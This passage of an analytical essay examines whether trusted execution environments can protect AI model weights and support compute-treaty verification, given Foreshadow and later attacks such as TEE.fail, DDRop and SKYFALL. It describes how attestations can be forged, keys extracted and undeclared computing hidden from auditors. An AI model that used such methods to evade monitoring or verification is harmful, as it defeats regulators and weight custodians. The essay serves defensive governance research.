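On October 9, 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX. Its next server processors, code-named Diamond Rapids, will be the last to include it. They are due to launch in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*). Intel had already dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. Intel will now concentrate on TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

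Intel says it is phasing out SGX to adapt to how customers use the cloud, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). LeMagIT reads this as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to extend TDX for cloud computing, business software and AI agents, including protected connections to other devices and encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

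Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, reports that this support includes security updates, so companies that still depend on enclaves will have to keep up with TCB recoveries for several more years. Companies that move to TDX will have to keep up with them too, since the round that Intel began in February 2026 was for TDX alone.

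## What the attack implies for model weights and AI verification

In 2023, five years after Foreshadow, two organizations used SGX to show how an AI developer could lease out a model without handing over its weights. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes the scenario in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment*. A "custodian" owns a powerful model and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own premises, but the custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights. The institute imagined the United States leasing models to its allies this way.

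In *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the startup Mithril Security explains how the demonstration it built works. The custodian ships the borrower a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and an enclave that does not yet contain the model. The enclave sends the custodian an attestation, which the custodian checks before sending the model. Before each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server whether the borrower has any quota left. If the custodian shuts that server down, the enclave rejects all further queries.

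Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a fuller design for large models on AI chips. The developer keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, and a separate key server checks attestations before releasing the decryption key. For models dangerous enough to attract attacks from the most capable states, the paper cites a 2024 RAND report that calls for TEEs protected against physical attack and a weight-encryption key that never leaves the TEE.

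Other proposals use similar hardware to check compliance with rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on AI development. In an attestable audit, for example, a developer uses a TEE to prove to a regulator that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, without revealing the model. Another proposal puts a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the AI chip, where it counts operations and produces records that an inspector can verify. Like an SGX enclave, this processor would have to keep secrets from its owner. Ansari rates both proposals as still needing research and development.

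### The argument from Foreshadow

A skeptic could argue from Foreshadow against all of these proposals:

1. The party that the TEE is supposed to constrain owns or runs the machine.
2. A flaw that lets this party read protected memory can also expose the keys behind attestation.
3. Outsiders can't easily tell a forged attestation from a real one.
4. The manufacturer can replace keys after a flaw comes to light, but nobody can recall copied weights.
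5. So neither the secrecy of weights nor a regulator's findings should rest on a TEE.

The AI governance documents that name Foreshadow don't go this far. Gloria Z, who wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites it as an example of how attackers can trick a processor into exposing protected memory, and adds that such flaws could be patched. Ansari lists it with Plundervolt and SGAxe as part of a "cautionary" history of how hard it is to secure enclaves in practice.

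Pattern Labs and Anthropic never mention Foreshadow. They list "CPU cache / side channel attacks" and the theft of an attestation signing key as separate risks, without noting that the first can lead to the second. The Future of Life Institute conceded only that its demonstration faced "specific hardware attacks that need mitigation." RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, lists SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV as off-the-shelf options and mentions neither Foreshadow nor side channels. It also repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access."

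Foreshadow was harder to avoid than the term "side channel" suggests. Careful code can prevent many side-channel leaks, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends it against a more recent attack on TDX, but such code did not help against Foreshadow.

The danger to weights is also greater than their size suggests. At one byte per second, the speed of L1TF Reloaded against ordinary virtual machines, copying a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take more than 30,000 years. But a 256-bit decryption key is 32 bytes, so an attacker who had located it could read it in about half a minute. The encrypted weights are in ordinary storage, where they are much easier to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could take them years in advance and wait for a way to decrypt them.

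The argument is weaker for verification. A regulator who learns of a flaw can demand patches and new keys, and then repeat an audit. A forged attestation might hide a violation for months, but it doesn't make later attestations worthless.

### Patched processors and newer TEEs

Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Foreshadow wasn't an isolated mistake, though they require different kinds of access. They are a reason to doubt trusted hardware even though Intel fixed Foreshadow years ago and AI now runs in confidential virtual machines and on GPUs with their own protection.

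TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025, requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attacker fits a device between a memory module and the motherboard to watch the encrypted traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from secondhand equipment for under $1,000. The attack worked against SGX and TDX on Intel servers and against SEV-SNP on AMD's newest servers. From a fully patched Intel machine, the researchers extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. On the AMD machine, they took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

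They also got around NVIDIA's GPU protection without breaking into the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel attestation. Applications that checked both, including a front end for a language model, accepted a machine that ran its workloads without TEE protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The team, which included Van Bulck of the Foreshadow paper, used $159 of parts to build a device that drops chosen writes to memory. The attacker needs one short visit to the server and control of its hypervisor and BIOS, after which the attack runs entirely in software. On TDX, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. They also gave a virtual machine of their own the measurement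 of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware signed the false report.

The attack matters for GPUs too because, according to Ansari, a TEE on the main processor verifies the attestation of an NVIDIA H100. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the main processor's TEE also decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. An attacker who could read that TEE's memory would get the weights before they reached the GPU, however good the GPU's own protection was.

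SKYFALL, from November 2026, affects AMD's SEV-SNP and requires control of the hypervisor but no physical access. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a virtual machine's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. Of the three attacks, SKYFALL is the most like Foreshadow, since it uses transient execution to read data left in the L1 data cache. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025, much as L1TF Reloaded exploited gaps in the fixes for L1TF.

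SKYFALL doesn't demonstrate the theft of an attestation key. AMD has a separate security processor sign attestations, which avoids one weakness of SGX, where the signing key was in an enclave like any other. But that processor can still sign a false attestation. In Mior, an attack on SEV-SNP published the same week, researchers who controlled the hypervisor and BIOS copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, without needing to steal the signing key.

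AMD has fixed SKYFALL in microcode, which server makers have to distribute. TEE.fail is harder to fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update can change the memory encryption it exploits. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

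Newer TEEs have weaker memory protections than the SGX that Foreshadow broke. To raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, Intel dropped the original SGX's checks for altered or out-of-date data from its server processors and used deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. TEE.fail exploits the repeated ciphertexts, and DDRop exploits the missing check for out-of-date data. AI models need the extra memory, so their developers can't simply go back to the older design.

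The Future of Life Institute's demonstration shows how this affects a borrower who owns the server. Foreshadow doesn't work on third-generation Xeons, but *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, target SGX on that generation using a device fitted between the processor and its memory. Nothing in the lease would stop the borrower from fitting such a device.

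### One layer among several

Another reply is that nobody has to rely on a TEE alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that a developer log every use of the key server and keep that server offline except when a TEE needs to load a model. They also recommend patching quickly and, for the most sensitive models, employing experts to look for unknown flaws. A slow network connection also helps because, as Gloria Z points out, a cable's bandwidth limits how much data can leave a building. This does little to protect the decryption key, which is tiny, but it makes the weights harder to steal, even in encrypted form.

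How much these layers add depends on who the attacker is. A hacker who breaks into a cloud company over the internet can't attach anything to a memory module, which rules out TEE.fail and DDRop. Even a hacker who takes over the hypervisor needs a flaw like SKYFALL on an unpatched machine. Without a TEE, the same break-in would expose the weights immediately. The case for TEEs is strongest against this kind of attacker, and Foreshadow barely weakens it, because Intel's fixes stop the original attack.

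A dishonest cloud employee is more dangerous, since they may have both administrative control and a key to the server room. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install, and list technicians and contractors among those who could do it. Cameras and locked cages make installing it riskier for the employee, and the cloud company has good reason to maintain them because its customers are paying for security.

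Since TEE.fail, some services have started checking that a TEE is in a known cloud facility, or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can't use it to pass these checks. The checks don't protect against an employee inside an approved facility, so they still depend on the facility's own security.

If the state under inspection owns the data center, it controls the cameras, the cages and the guards, so most of the security layers that restrain an employee would not restrain the state. It can have engineers work on a server for as long as they like, and it may also have influence over the chip manufacturer. Gloria Z considers attacks on the memory connection "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state trying to evade a treaty.

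Ansari argues that hardware can still be useful against states, even if it can't prevent tampering, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This follows the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but tries to make sure that someone would notice. Ansari adds that the most advanced physical attacks, in which a laboratory edits a chip's circuits, would be impractical on thousands of chips.

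DDRop weakens the point about scale, because it requires no changes to the chip and costs little per server. It weakens the argument about evidence less, because an inspector who opened a server might find an extra circuit board under a memory module. A state with enough warning could remove the board first, so detection would depend largely on surprise inspections. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

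Detecting an attack afterwards is much less useful to a developer whose weights are on the server than to inspectors. Inspectors who discover a forged attestation can still act on the violation, but a developer who discovers a theft can't get the weights back. Parties to a treaty might accept hardware that a state could tamper with, as long as the state risked being caught. A company that leased its best model to an unfriendly state, protected only by the same hardware, would take a much greater risk.

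Gloria Z sees commercial demand as a further reason for optimism. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the startup Tinfoil have designed AI services around TEEs to prove to users that nobody else can read their conversations. A user's app checks an attestation much as a treaty auditor would. These companies therefore have their own reasons to pay for better TEEs, published code and outside audits, and regulators could build on the result. But Gloria Z also sees a limit to this incentive, since a company gains customers by protecting them from a dishonest cloud operator but gains very little by making the same product withstand a hostile state.

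### Computing that no attestation covers

Even an unbreakable TEE would not show an auditor everything a server is running, because an attestation covers only one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one on the same server that runs a different model without the required monitoring, and neither virtual machine can detect the other. If the operator reports only the first, the auditor will receive genuine attestations that don't reveal the second.

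Gloria Z gives a rough calculation of how much a small gap could matter. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator secretly uses 1% of this capacity:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 GPUs

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

100 days = 8,640,000 seconds

10¹⁷ × 8,640,000 = 8.64 × 10²³ operations

This is close to 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty. Reaching exactly 10²⁴ would take 116 days if the GPUs ran at full speed throughout, which a real training run wouldn't achieve. At half speed, it would take 231 days. The time needed also depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the same 100 GPUs would need more than three years to reach that.

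An auditor therefore has to account for all the computing in the building, and TEEs can do only part of this. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with the building's power use and network traffic. The auditor could also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs, or have a GPU run a quick calculation on data that should already be in its memory. If the memory secretly held something else, the calculation would take too long.

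Electricity meters and reruns don't depend on a secret inside the suspect's chips, so a flaw like Foreshadow wouldn't defeat them. It's less clear that they could find a missing 1%. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms, and expects it to be poor at distinguishing AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Gloria Z says this kind of accounting has no settled solution, even for a data center at a known location.

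### Auditing the hardware

Gloria Z concludes that the security flaws in TEEs are "numerous and fixable," and that the biggest problem is auditing the hardware itself. An auditor can read a program's source code, rebuild it and compare the result with the measurement in an attestation. Auditors have no comparable way to check that a finished chip matches its design, and manufacturers keep most of the design secret. An inspector could visit the factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

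Gloria Z finds the manufacturers' keys the hardest part of this to accept. A verifier trusts an attestation because Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has certified the chip's key. Forging a report with Foreshadow required breaking into a processor, but anyone with access to the certifying key could produce valid attestations for any software without having a chip. That includes the manufacturer and any government that could compel it. Rival states could hardly base a treaty on keys that companies in only one of them control.

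Gloria Z favors open hardware as the remedy. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the small security component that holds a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain such open designs. Several parties could also share control of the certifying keys. Another approach derives a chip's identity from tiny physical variations in its silicon, so no manufacturer has to generate the key.

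An open security component would make attestation keys easier to trust, but it wouldn't have prevented Foreshadow from reading an enclave's data. That flaw was in the main processor's cache and address translation, which are far more complex and only partly described by Intel. Opening an entire processor or AI chip to inspection would take much longer than publishing the design of one component. On-chip counting of operations is a narrower change, yet Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before the new chips are in wide use. If chipmakers started now, the chips would reach wide use between 2032 and the end of 2034.
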